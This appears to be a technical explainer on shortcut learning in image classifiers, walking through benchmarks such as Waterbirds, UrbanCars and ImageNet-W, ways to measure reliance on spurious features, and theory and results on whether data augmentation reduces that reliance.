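# Does Data Augmentation Reduce a Neural Network's Reliance on Shortcuts?

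## What is a shortcut, and how can one tell whether a network relies on it?

In machine learning, a shortcut, or spurious feature, is a cue that predicts the correct label in a network's training data but whose link to the label can break where people later use the network. The usual example is grass behind cows. Most photographs of cows show a pasture, so a network that detects grass does well on them but fails on a cow at the beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected such failures from several fields and argued that they are symptoms of one problem. One example is a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to recognise the hospital system, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to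 predict pneumonia from each hospital's rate of the disease.

Data augmentation, or training a network on altered copies of its examples, is often recommended to reduce reliance on shortcuts. To judge whether it works, we need to measure how much a network relies on a shortcut. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this.

### A mallard on a lake

Suppose a network has to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, and one photograph shows a mallard on a lake. The bird's body, bill and feet are the core feature, because they make "waterbird" the correct label. The lake is a shortcut, because waterbirds are usually found on water but a mallard in a forest is still a waterbird. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that which features count as shortcuts depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the lake would be the core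 feature and the bird's appearance would be the shortcut. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water, from those that arise in collecting the data, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned this task into Waterbirds, now a standard benchmark. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection, using the outlines supplied with it, and pasted each bird onto a new background: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of each shortcut, so Waterbirds has four: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water,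 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. These counts come from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, which lists them in reverse order; the order here is corrected to match the 95% rule and the original figure of 56 waterbirds on land. The validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. They hold 1,199 and 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023).

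Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the network weights that minimise the average error over the training examples, (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the network's output for image xᵢ and yᵢ is the label. As Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) note in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, the shortcut does not appear in this objective, so nothing discourages its use. On Waterbirds, a network that predicted "waterbird" whenever it detected water would be right on 95% of the training images, and training would penalise it for ignoring the bird only on the remaining 240.

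Augmentation changes the training examples and leaves the objective unchanged. Generic augmentation uses edits not aimed at a particular shortcut, such as crops, flips, colour changes, Mixup (which blends two images and their labels) and CutMix (which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion). Flipping a photo of a mallard on a lake, for example, leaves the lake in the background. Targeted augmentation changes one known shortcut and keeps the label correct, for instance by pasting the mallard into a forest with the label "waterbird". The result is a counterfactual example, a minimally edited copy in which only the shortcut changes. The term also covers edits that change the core feature and the label but keep the shortcut, such as replacing the mallard with a woodpecker on the same lake and changing the label to "landbird".

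The coverage of a set of augmentations is the set of shortcuts that they randomise. New backgrounds cover the lake but not, for example, a blur that one camera left on all the waterbirds. An edited copy is a false accept if, for example, the cutting tool has removed the mallard's bill and feet but the copy still enters training as a waterbird. Regularisation limits how closely a network can fit its training examples, either by penalising large weights (an ℓ2 penalty) or by stopping training early.

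### Present, encoded, relied on

The data may contain a shortcut, a network may encode it, and the network's predictions may depend on it. These are three separate claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

Geirhos and colleagues call a usable cue in the data a shortcut opportunity, but a network does not necessarily rely on it. In a toy experiment, they trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have learned this shortcut from the same data. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) built a case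 where the cue, whether a photograph of an animal or plant came from Asia or Europe, was too hard to detect. A linear classifier trained on a pretrained network's features could not identify the region better than chance, so any correlation between region and label was of little practical use.

Researchers usually test whether a network's internal features encode a property by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the property from those features while the network stays frozen. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a successful probe means that the network uses the property. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs so that tense could not help with the task. With their simplest encoder, a probe for tense still reached 82.2% accuracy, compared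 with 82.4% when the same encoder was trained on an equal amount of unrestricted data. Guessing would give 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors, since a comparable probe reached only about 60% when the vectors started out random. But in a further synthetic experiment, networks encoded properties that were pure noise with respect to the task.

Chest X-ray models show the same split between encoding and use on real images. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how well a probe could read each of 24 patient attributes from a model's features, and how much worse a linear classifier detected disease after they removed the attribute's linear trace. They scored both by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes read the patient's sex at 0.942, yet removing it lowered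 the disease score by less than 0.001. Probes read heart failure at only 0.774, but removing it lowered the disease score by 0.018, the most of any attribute. The method detects only linear use (a nonlinear probe could still recover sex at 0.97 after the removal), and it measures association, so it does not prove that heart failure itself drives the predictions. Even so, the results suggest that a high probe score is not a reliable sign that a model relies on an attribute. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* likewise found that how strongly a model encodes an attribute is a poor measure of how far it may be using it.

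A network can also encode a core feature without using it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The bottom half defined the label, but the digit always matched the label in training. On test images where the digit did not match the label, accuracy was 0%. Yet a simple classifier on the networks' frozen features could distinguish coats from dresses with high accuracy.

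A network's reliance on a shortcut is therefore how much its predictions change when someone changes only the shortcut. Attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a prediction, are at best indirect evidence of reliance.

### Measuring reliance by behaviour

The simplest measure is accuracy on a test set where the correlation no longer holds. An ordinary held-out test set can't reveal a shortcut that still works on it. In the stars and moons example, rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would all classify the held-out images correctly. *Noise or Signal* (2020) broke the correlation by pasting objects from nine broad classes of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, onto backgrounds from random classes. Pasting leaves traces that could themselves lower accuracy, so the study also pasted objects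 onto backgrounds from their own class and defined the BG-Gap as the difference in accuracy between the two pasted sets. For networks trained on the benchmark's own data, the gap was 12.6 to 22 percentage points.

Sometimes the training data already contains the counterexamples. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, collects training examples that contain a suspect cue but whose true label contradicts it. It then compares how often the classifier predicts the label associated with the cue on these examples and on a control group that lacks the cue. If the difference is not statistically significant, the method drops the cue as a suspect before doing any work with edited text. This is a sensible screen that takes little effort, but it cannot establish on its own whether the classifier relies on the cue, because examples with the cue may differ from the controls in other ways. Like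 any broken-correlation test, it also covers only the correlations its designers thought of.

Worst-group accuracy is a network's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. For a network that relies on the background, that group will usually be waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Someone has to label the shortcut in every test image, so the measure can't be used for a shortcut nobody has noticed. It can also overstate or understate a network's reliance on the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that last-layer retraining, which keeps a trained network's internal features and refits only its final classifier, can raise worst-group accuracy while the network remains susceptible to the spurious feature.

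In the other direction, a group can do badly for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Bell and colleagues compared 22 methods across several benchmarks and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. To find out why, they asked how much better a network trained with extra weight on small groups explains the worst group's labels than a standard network does:

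K = log [ P(worst-group labels | reweighted network) / P(worst-group labels | standard network) ]

A high K means that the task is hard because of the spurious correlation. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so shortcuts probably explain little of the low worst-group accuracy on NICO++ (38% on average across methods). A ranking of augmentation methods on NICO++ would therefore be weak evidence of how much they reduce reliance on shortcuts.

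Editing individual images comes closer to the definition. The flip rate is the share of predictions that change when only the shortcut does:

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)]

where xᵢ′ is the edited copy and the bracket counts 1 for a changed prediction and 0 otherwise. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses this formula for language models that decide cases from written descriptions, swapping names and other details that should not matter. Its control deserves copying. Trivial edits, to punctuation or a single synonym, already flipped about 5% of decisions, so only a rate well above that counts as evidence. For the mallard, the matching control would be to swap one lake for another.

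One can also search for the smallest meaningful edit that flips a prediction and look at what changed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows two such edits for a classifier of smiling faces. One altered the mouth, while the other made a watermark more opaque without changing the mouth, which suggests that the classifier was using the watermark.

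The flip rate misses any change in score that leaves the predicted label the same. Suppose the mallard's score for "waterbird" drops from 9 to 3 when the lake is replaced with a forest, while its score for "landbird" stays at 2. The flip rate records nothing, though most of the network's margin came from the lake. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) therefore measure the change in score itself, Δ = z(x) − z(x′), where z is the raw score of the originally predicted class and x′ is the image with the cue removed. They discard pairs in which the removal failed, altered other content or left conspicuous artefacts, since Δ would then partly measure the editing. They also keep only pairs whose Δ passes a threshold, which suits their purpose of tracing cues that matter, but an average over those pairs would overstate how common reliance is. Raw scores also lack a common scale, since multiplying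 all of a network's scores by ten multiplies Δ by ten without changing any prediction. Both the flip rate and Δ can miss a redundant shortcut, because reeds left in the picture may be enough to sustain the prediction after the lake is removed.

The last two measures test the network on images that contain only the shortcut or only the core feature. When *Noise or Signal* covered the objects with tiles of their own background, networks trained on its data still classified 42 to 46% of the images correctly, where guessing among nine classes gives about 11%. This proves that the networks can use backgrounds, but not that they do so when the object is visible. Similarly, high accuracy on images with only the core feature doesn't prove that a network relies on that feature when the shortcut is also present. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds and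 tested it on full images and on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the full images and 93.7% on grey. When they removed every exception from the training data, so that background and label always agreed, accuracy fell to 38.4% on the full images but stayed at 94% on grey. Testing only on grey would have missed this drop. Blanking out a region can also introduce a cue of its own. In the images with digits on top, a black upper half may look more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels.

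### Benchmarks with more than one shortcut

Waterbirds has one deliberate shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to have two. Each image shows a car in the centre, and the task is to classify it as an urban type, such as a sedan or hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck or van. The background is also either urban (an alley, a crosswalk) or country (a forest road, a field road), as is a second object to the right of the car (a fireplug or stop sign, or a cow or horse). In the training set, the background matches the car's type in 95% of images, and the object independently matches it at the same rate. Both therefore match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of images, only the background fails to match in 4.75%, only the object fails to match in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000 training images. The test set is balanced.

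Li and colleagues argue that worst-group accuracy suits this design badly because it covers only the images where both cues are unusual, so it cannot separate the effects of the two shortcuts. They instead measure how far accuracy falls below in-distribution accuracy, which is the average over groups weighted by their shares of the training data. The BG Gap is the drop on images where only the background is unusual, the CoObj Gap is the drop where only the co-occurring object is unusual, and the BG+CoObj Gap is the drop where both are.

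Their other benchmark, ImageNet-W, tests for a shortcut already present in ImageNet. Many training images in the "carton" class carry a watermark in Chinese characters, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. Li and colleagues overlaid a similar transparent watermark on every validation image, across all 1,000 classes, and compared accuracy with and without it. The change in accuracy, called the IN-W Gap, was −26.7 percentage points for a standard ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

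Some of that loss could come from the watermark covering part of the object. The Carton Gap addresses this problem by measuring how much accuracy on real cartons rises when the watermark is added, since covering part of a box should not make it easier to recognise. For the same network, accuracy rose by 40 points. ImageNet-W compares each image with and without the watermark, so it is closer to the definition of reliance than the UrbanCars gaps, which compare groups of different images. However, the figures depend on the watermark. When it was the English word "shortcut" instead of the Chinese, the same network lost only about 6 points.

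### What an average can hide

The UrbanCars shares make it easy to see what average accuracy leaves out. Networks A and B in the table are hypothetical, and B is a variant of A produced by some change in training.

| | Share of training data | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and object both usual | 90.25% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Only the background unusual | 4.75% | 80% | 75% |
| Only the object unusual | 4.75% | 85% | 85% |
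| Both unusual | 0.25% | 40% | 40% |
| Weighted average | | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| BG Gap | | 17.3 points | 22.9 points |

Network A's average accuracy is 0.9025 × 99 + 0.0475 × 80 + 0.0475 × 85 + 0.0025 × 40, or about 97.3%. Despite this high average, its accuracy is about 17 points below it when only the background is unusual, 12 points below when only the object is, and 57 points below when both are. Images with both cues unusual have little effect on the average, which would drop by only a tenth of a point if accuracy on them fell from 40% to zero.

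Network B has the higher average accuracy and the wider background gap. Images with the usual background are 19 times as common as those with an unusual one, so one extra point of accuracy on them raises the average as much as 19 extra points on the others. A change in training can therefore raise average accuracy by making the network rely more on the background. Worst-group accuracy does not reveal this greater reliance either, since it is 40% for both networks.

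So a higher average does not show lower reliance, and an augmentation that raises the average may have left reliance on the shortcut unchanged or increased it. Real networks can also have a high average accuracy and a much lower accuracy on their worst group. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' standard network averaged 97.3%, with the groups weighted by their training shares, but got 60.0% on its worst group. They trained another network with a strong ℓ2 penalty and group DRO, which minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average error. That network had a slightly lower average, 96.6%, but got 84.6% on its worst group.

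## Why would augmentation change the features a network learns?

Standard training does not penalise reliance on a shortcut, but that alone doesn't explain why a network would favour a shortcut over a more reliable feature. In Waterbirds, for example, the background points to the wrong label in 5% of the training images, while the bird never does. Two theoretical explanations are that gradient descent learns simple features first and that it favours solutions that classify the training examples by a wide margin. Augmentation can interfere with this preference for shortcuts by breaking the link between the shortcut and the label, making the shortcut harder to learn, or making rare core features more common.

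### Simple features come first

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the current error. A feature that reduces the error on its own grows from the first step, while one that helps only in combination with others grows more slowly. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) worked out the consequences for a simple case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*.

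Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label y is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, so y = −x₁x₂. This "exclusive or" (XOR) is the core feature, and neither number predicts the label by itself. The third number, x₃, is the shortcut, and it equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples, so λ = 0.05 would match Waterbirds. The other d − 3 numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which bases each step on a random batch of examples.

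At the start, what matters is how strongly each number correlates with the label. The average of y·x₃ is 1 − 2λ, or 0.9 when λ = 0.05, while the averages of y·x₁ and y·x₂ are zero. The shortcut therefore gets a direct push from the first batch, whereas XOR gets one only through hidden units whose random starting weights already align with x₁ − x₂ or x₁ + x₂. In the proof, both features then grow geometrically, but the constant push on the shortcut is larger by a factor of about √d, or 100 when d = 10,000, ignoring logarithmic terms.

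Later, learning the shortcut slows the learning of the core feature. The network minimises the logistic loss, so an example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^γ). Here γ is the example's margin, the network's score for the correct label, which is negative if the prediction is wrong. The factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and only 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once x₃ gives most examples a large margin, those examples contribute almost nothing to further learning, including learning XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, if exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions as d grows, even with about as much training data as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

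"Rare enough" is a strong condition, because the share of exceptions must shrink towards zero as d grows. In Waterbirds, the share is fixed at 5%. For a fixed share, the paper has only simulations and a simplified analysis of one hidden unit. In the simulations, with d = 100, XOR eventually overtook the shortcut when exceptions were common enough, but some hidden units kept responding to the shortcut. In the one-unit analysis, if λ is the share of exceptions, the core feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ) once the shortcut has settled. This rate is 0.28 with 5% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so the core feature would take about three times as long to catch up with 1%. A real network need not follow these figures, but they illustrate why a few exceptions may have little effect for a long time.

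Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had found similar behaviour in earlier experiments, reported in *Complexity Matters*. In their Boolean task, each feature is a parity, the product of several ±1 numbers, and the shortcut multiplies far fewer numbers than the core feature. The networks learned the core feature later when the shortcut was easier, and they retained the shortcut afterwards. So a network that has learned to recognise birds may well still have a detector for water.

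### Why a perfect core feature may not be enough

A network can rely on a shortcut even when the core feature predicts every training label correctly. This can happen even with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a single-author preprint, builds on earlier results about linear classifiers. When a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the max-margin solution, which is the weight vector, among all those of the same length, whose smallest margin on any training example is largest.

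Suppose two numbers describe each photograph. The first is the bird's shape, which is +3 for waterbirds and −3 for landbirds, and the second is the background, which is +4 for water and −4 for land. In this training set, the two numbers always have the same sign. A classifier that uses only the shape has weights (1, 0) and a margin of 3 on every example. The weights (0.6, 0.8) also have length 1 but give a margin of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Gradient descent tends towards the second classifier because its margin is larger, even though the first is always correct. For a waterbird on land, the second classifier's score is 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4, so it predicts "landbird".

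The shortcut gets weight in this example because of its size (how strongly it shows up in the input), not because the core feature is flawed. Cleaner labels or sharper photographs of the birds would therefore not remove that weight.

### Augmentation as a simulated experiment

The most direct remedy is to break the correlation. In the XOR model, replacing x₃ with a coin flip in a share q of the examples lowers the average of y·x₃ from 1 − 2λ to (1 − q)(1 − 2λ). With λ = 0.05, editing half the examples lowers it from 0.9 to 0.45, and editing all of them lowers it to zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar don't analyse augmentation, but they make the same argument about discarding examples from the larger groups, which raises the effective share of exceptions. Their theory therefore predicts that the network will pick up the shortcut more slowly at first.

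The effect of augmentation can also be described causally. In bird photographs, the kind of bird influences the background, because waterbirds live near water. An intervention would set the background by some outside means, such as a coin flip, without changing the bird. This is impractical with live birds, but pasting a bird onto a randomly chosen background produces much the same data. Alavi credits the idea that augmentation can simulate interventions to Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), among others. In related work on self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled data, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) proved that augmentations that vary all the "style" factors of an input isolate its "content".

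Under the causal reading, the edit must leave the core feature intact, and the new background must be independent of the label. If someone pasted waterbirds only onto backgrounds from other waterbird photographs, every image would change, but the background would still correlate with the label. Whatever the edits leave unchanged also counts as content, so a shortcut they don't change remains as useful for predicting the label as before.

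An intervention also supplies information that the original data lack. When bird and habitat both predict the label in training, the data are consistent with two tasks, recognising birds and recognising habitats. The two tasks assign opposite labels to an image in which bird and habitat disagree. Alavi shows that any classifier's accuracies on such images under the two tasks must add up to 100%, so no training method can do well on both. Adding an image of a mallard pasted into a forest and labelled "waterbird" specifies that the task is to recognise birds, but the person who designs the edit must already know that.

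Randomising a feature in training does not guarantee that a network will ignore it on every input. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) cites earlier work by Azulay and Weiss on networks trained with many shifted and rescaled copies of images. Shifting the input by a single pixel could still change those networks' predictions on images far from the training data.

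### How many examples need editing?

Alavi's linear model gives an exact answer for an idealised case. It also covers several shortcuts and faulty edits, but the case of one shortcut with perfect edits is enough to show the effect of editing only part of the data.

Labels are +1 or −1, equally often. An input consists of two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, and each has a fixed size and a sign. The sign of a feature matches the label with probability r, and the two features err independently of each other. Given unlimited data, logistic regression, the standard linear classifier trained on the logistic loss, then adds or subtracts for each feature

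log(r / (1 − r))

depending on the feature's sign. Call this amount the feature's weight in the decision. (The coefficient itself is this amount divided by the feature's size, so size has no effect on the decision.) The formula is the ordinary log-odds of probability theory. A cue that is right 19 times out of 20 has odds of 19 to 1, and log 19 = 2.94.

Suppose the core feature matches the label with probability 0.90, perhaps because some birds are hard to make out, and the shortcut matches it with probability 0.95. Their weights are then 2.20 and 2.94, so the classifier follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree. Randomising the shortcut in a share q of the examples lowers its overall agreement with the label to 0.95(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.95 − 0.45q, because a randomised shortcut matches the label half the time. The table gives the results, with both accuracies measured on unedited images.

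| Share of training examples edited | Shortcut's agreement with label | Shortcut's weight (core: 2.20) | Accuracy on images like the original data | Accuracy where the shortcut contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 2.94 | 95% | 0% |
| 25% | 0.8375 | 1.64 | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.97 | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 0.545 | 0.18 | 90% | 90% |
| All | 0.50 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

The core feature outweighs the shortcut once the shortcut's agreement falls below 0.90, which takes edits to about 11% of the examples. Below that point, changing the shortcut never changes a prediction, so the flip rate drops from 100% to zero. The model still relies on the shortcut to some extent, however. With half the examples edited, reversing the shortcut moves the score by 2 × 0.97 = 1.94, and the shortcut's weight reaches zero only when every example is edited. The leftover weight doesn't change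 any predictions in this model, because the core feature always contributes 2.20 in one direction or the other. In a real photograph with a small or half-hidden bird, it could decide the prediction.

Editing also lowers accuracy on images like the original data, from 95% to 90%, because the shortcut was the better predictor on those images.

The max-margin case differs because it depends on which combinations of features occur in training, not on how often they occur. If one edited image of a waterbird on land is added to the example with contributions of 3 and 4, any positive weight on the background lowers the margin on that image, and any negative weight lowers it on the others. The best weight for the background is therefore zero, whereas getting to zero in the logistic case would take edits to every image. But gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution extremely slowly, and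 the result assumes that the core feature is never wrong and that there is no penalty on large weights.

Waterbirds is a reason not to take the max-margin result literally. Its training set already contains 240 images that break the correlation, so by this logic standard training should give the background no weight, but measurements show that it does give it weight. The linear model leaves out details peculiar to a single image, which a network could memorise to get an exception right without learning about birds. The model also receives its features as separate numbers that an edit can change one at a time, whereas a real network has to learn to detect them.

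The conclusion about complete editing seems to carry over to real networks. Alavi trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts. The randomised shortcuts had an average measured influence of 0.10 on the network's score, compared with 5.27 for those left unchanged. Alavi used AI tools to develop the theory and draft its proofs, and an AI model reviewed them, so the more elaborate theorems deserve independent checking, though the one-shortcut case is simple enough to verify by hand.

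### Rare core features and memorised images

Shen and colleagues' model does include details that a network can memorise. Its main theorems concern data in which the core evidence takes several forms, some rare. For instance, a cow's shape looks different when it faces left than when it faces right. If nearly all the cows in the training set face right, a network may learn the right-facing shape and memorise the few exceptions.

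An image in the model is a set of patches. One patch contains a core feature, which is one of K patterns v₁, …, v_K multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). Pattern vₖ appears in a share ρₖ of the images. The first pattern is common and the rest are rare. Another patch contains strong random noise of size s. The noise is unrelated to the label, but it is different in every image, so a network can use it to memorise individual images. The remaining patches contain at most a weak trace of a core pattern pointing to the wrong class.

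The network applies a handful of filters to every patch, passes each result through an activation function and adds everything up. For small inputs z, the activation behaves like z^q, with q at least 3, so a filter that barely matches a pattern learns it slowly at first and then much faster. If g is the overlap between a filter and pattern k, it grows roughly as

dg/dt ≈ ρₖ g^(q−1)

Starting from a small random overlap σ₀, the network needs a time of about 1/(ρₖ σ₀^(q−2)) to learn the pattern. By a similar calculation, memorising the noise patch of one of the n training images takes about n/(s^q σ₀^(q−2)). The network learns the pattern before it memorises the images only if the first time is much shorter than the second, which means

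n ρₖ ≫ s^q

The left-hand side is the number of training images that contain the pattern. Ignoring constants, suppose there are 1,000 images of cows and s^q = 50. A pattern then has to appear in well over 50 images for the network to learn it. If 980 of the cows face right and 20 face left, the network learns the right-facing shape and memorises the other 20 images. It then classifies those 20 images correctly by a wide margin, so they hardly affect the weights and the network never learns the left-facing shape.

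Adding a mirrored copy of every image gives 2,000 images, with 1,000 cows facing each way, so both patterns now easily pass the threshold. Shen and colleagues model augmentation this way, as a set of transformations that turn each pattern into the others until all K are equally common. They prove that a network trained without augmentation does little better than guess on new images with rare patterns when it first fits all its training images with a clear margin. If rare patterns make up half of all images, its error rate is at least about 25%. With augmentation, the error is close to zero at the same stage. Linear models also memorise noise, but only when the noise is much stronger relative to the core feature, so augmentation should help non-linear networks in a wider range of cases.

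The proof doesn't rule out that the network would eventually learn the rare patterns with longer training. It assumes that inputs have far more dimensions than there are training images and that the transformations exchange the core patterns perfectly. It also concerns noise that differs from image to image, whereas a shortcut recurs across images.

Shen and colleagues give an informal argument about shortcuts. Suppose that grass appears in 90% of cow images and 10% of other images. A grass detector's early growth is then proportional to the difference, 0.8, and it competes with core patterns that grow in proportion to their frequencies ρₖ. All three effects of augmentation can change this competition. Pasting in random backgrounds shrinks the difference between the classes. Mirroring raises the frequency of rare core patterns. Blurring might weaken the grass, whose texture consists of fine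 detail, more than the cow's outline. The network would then learn grass more slowly, even though it remains just as typical of cows.

In another experiment that supports the point about frequency, they trained a small convolutional network on synthetic inputs of 15 pixels, where one pixel carried the label and the rest were noise. They compared a training set in which the informative pixel appeared equally often in every position with a larger one that added examples where it was always pixel 3. Unless the noise was very strong, the larger set gave the same or lower accuracy on balanced test data, although every added example was correctly labelled. An augmentation's effect on the balance between features can therefore matter more than the number of images it adds.

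### Moving a shortcut by two pixels

Shen and colleagues tested whether augmentation can make a shortcut harder to learn while leaving its correlation with the label intact. They used 32 × 32-pixel photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. They generated one row of random pixel values and added it as a horizontal line to some of the images, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. The line was the same for both classes, so only its vertical position indicated the label. They varied the share of training images with a line and tested every network on images without one.

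They compared three ways of training. The baseline used the central 28 × 28 pixels of each image. Random cropping, a standard augmentation, took a 28 × 28 window from a different place each time, which moved both the animal and the line. The third method moved only the line, shifting it up or down by at most two pixels in each pass through the data, and left the rest of the image as in the baseline.

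When the line was in row 15 for cats and row 16 for dogs, shifting it by up to two pixels made the two ranges overlap heavily. Height then no longer separated the classes well, and accuracy stayed about the same for almost any share of images with a line, as expected when a correlation is broken. But height still separated the classes when the line started in rows 9 and 22, or 12 and 19. In the first case, the shifted lines fell in rows 7 to 11 for cats and 20 to 24 for dogs, so a line in the upper half still always meant "cat". Moving the line improved test accuracy here too. Since nothing else in the images had changed, the gain must have come from the line becoming harder to learn. Random cropping could raise accuracy further, and Shen and colleagues attribute this to cropping also shifting useful features of the animals.

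The experiment is well controlled, but it measures something narrower than reliance. Higher accuracy on images without a line suggests that the networks had learned more about cats and dogs. We can't infer from it how they would classify a cat with a line in the lower half, and they may still have followed the line, since it remained a perfect cue wherever it appeared. The result also illustrates the theory more than it tests it, because the network in the theorems adds up its patches without regard to their order and so could hardly have used the height of a line.

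### Learning a second feature

Augmentation can also make a network learn more features by partly hiding some of them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, study a model in which every class has two features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft, and either is enough to identify it. Most images show both. Standard training learns one feature of each class well and the other hardly at all, because once the network can classify an image by the nose, training on that image does little to make it learn the tail. The paper proves that an augmentation that sometimes weakens one of the two features, as a random crop might, leads the network to learn both.

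Both features in this model are core features, so the theorem does not directly concern shortcuts, but the same reasoning would apply if the features were a bird and a lake instead of a nose and a tail. Cropping out the lake would push the network to learn the bird, while cropping out the bird and keeping the label "waterbird" would push it to learn the lake. Generic augmentation could have either effect, depending on which feature it removes more often.

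## Do the usual image augmentations reduce reliance on shortcuts?

Generic augmentations reduce reliance on some shortcuts and increase it on others. The clearest example is random cropping, which is used to train most modern image networks. It raises average accuracy but can also make a network depend more on backgrounds and textures. Whether an augmentation helps depends mostly on which cues remain visible in the edited image and how that image is labeled.

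### What each edit changes

| Augmentation | What it does | Cues it can disturb | Cues it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop | Cuts out a randomly placed rectangle and enlarges it to full size | Positions, sizes, outlines, anything near the edges | Textures, colours and scenery that fill the frame |
| Flip | Mirrors the image left to right | Whether a cue is on the left or the right | Its height in the image, and its appearance |
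| Colour jitter | Randomly shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | Tints, lighting, background colour | Shapes, scenery, written text |
| Blur | Averages neighbouring pixels | Fine texture, noise | Colours, large objects |
| Cutout | Covers a random square with one colour | Small cues in one place | Cues that fill the frame or appear twice |
| Mixup | Blends two images pixel by pixel and mixes their labels in the same proportion | The strength of every cue | The match between a cue and its label |
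| CutMix | Pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels by area | Small cues in one place | The match between scenery and label |
| AugMix | Blends an image with several randomly distorted copies of itself | Fine texture, colours, exact positions | Scenery, large objects |

None of these edits puts a waterbird on land. Colour jitter can turn the lake green and a crop can remove most of it, but the remaining water still appears mainly with waterbirds. Mixup and CutMix do bring in other scenery, but the labels come with it. Mixup picks a number λ between 0 and 1 and computes

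x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Suppose mixup blends 70% of an image of a waterbird on a lake with 30% of an image of a landbird in a forest. The label is then 70% "waterbird", so the lake predicts it as well as the bird does. Mixing weakens the correlation between background and label only if one of the images was already an exception, such as a waterbird in a forest. These augmentations can therefore hide a shortcut or make it harder to learn, but they do little to weaken its correlation with the label.

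### A watermark, a background and a fireplug

ImageNet-W is a copy of the ImageNet validation set with a watermark typical of "carton" photographs overlaid on every image. Li and colleagues used it to compare ResNet-50 networks trained with different augmentations.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Points lost with the watermark | Points gained on cartons | Rise in average "carton" probability (points) |
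|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 26.7 | 40 | 7.6 |
| Mixup | 76.1% | 18.6 | 38 | 3.4 |
| Cutout | 77.0% | 18.0 | 32 | 2.9 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 16.8 | 36 | 2.6 |
| CutMix | 78.5% | 14.8 | 22 | 1.9 |

All four augmentations reduced the loss, CutMix by almost half, but none came close to removing it. Part of the improvement may be unrelated to the shortcut, because a network trained with Cutout, which covers squares of the image, may be better at recognising objects that the watermark partly hides.

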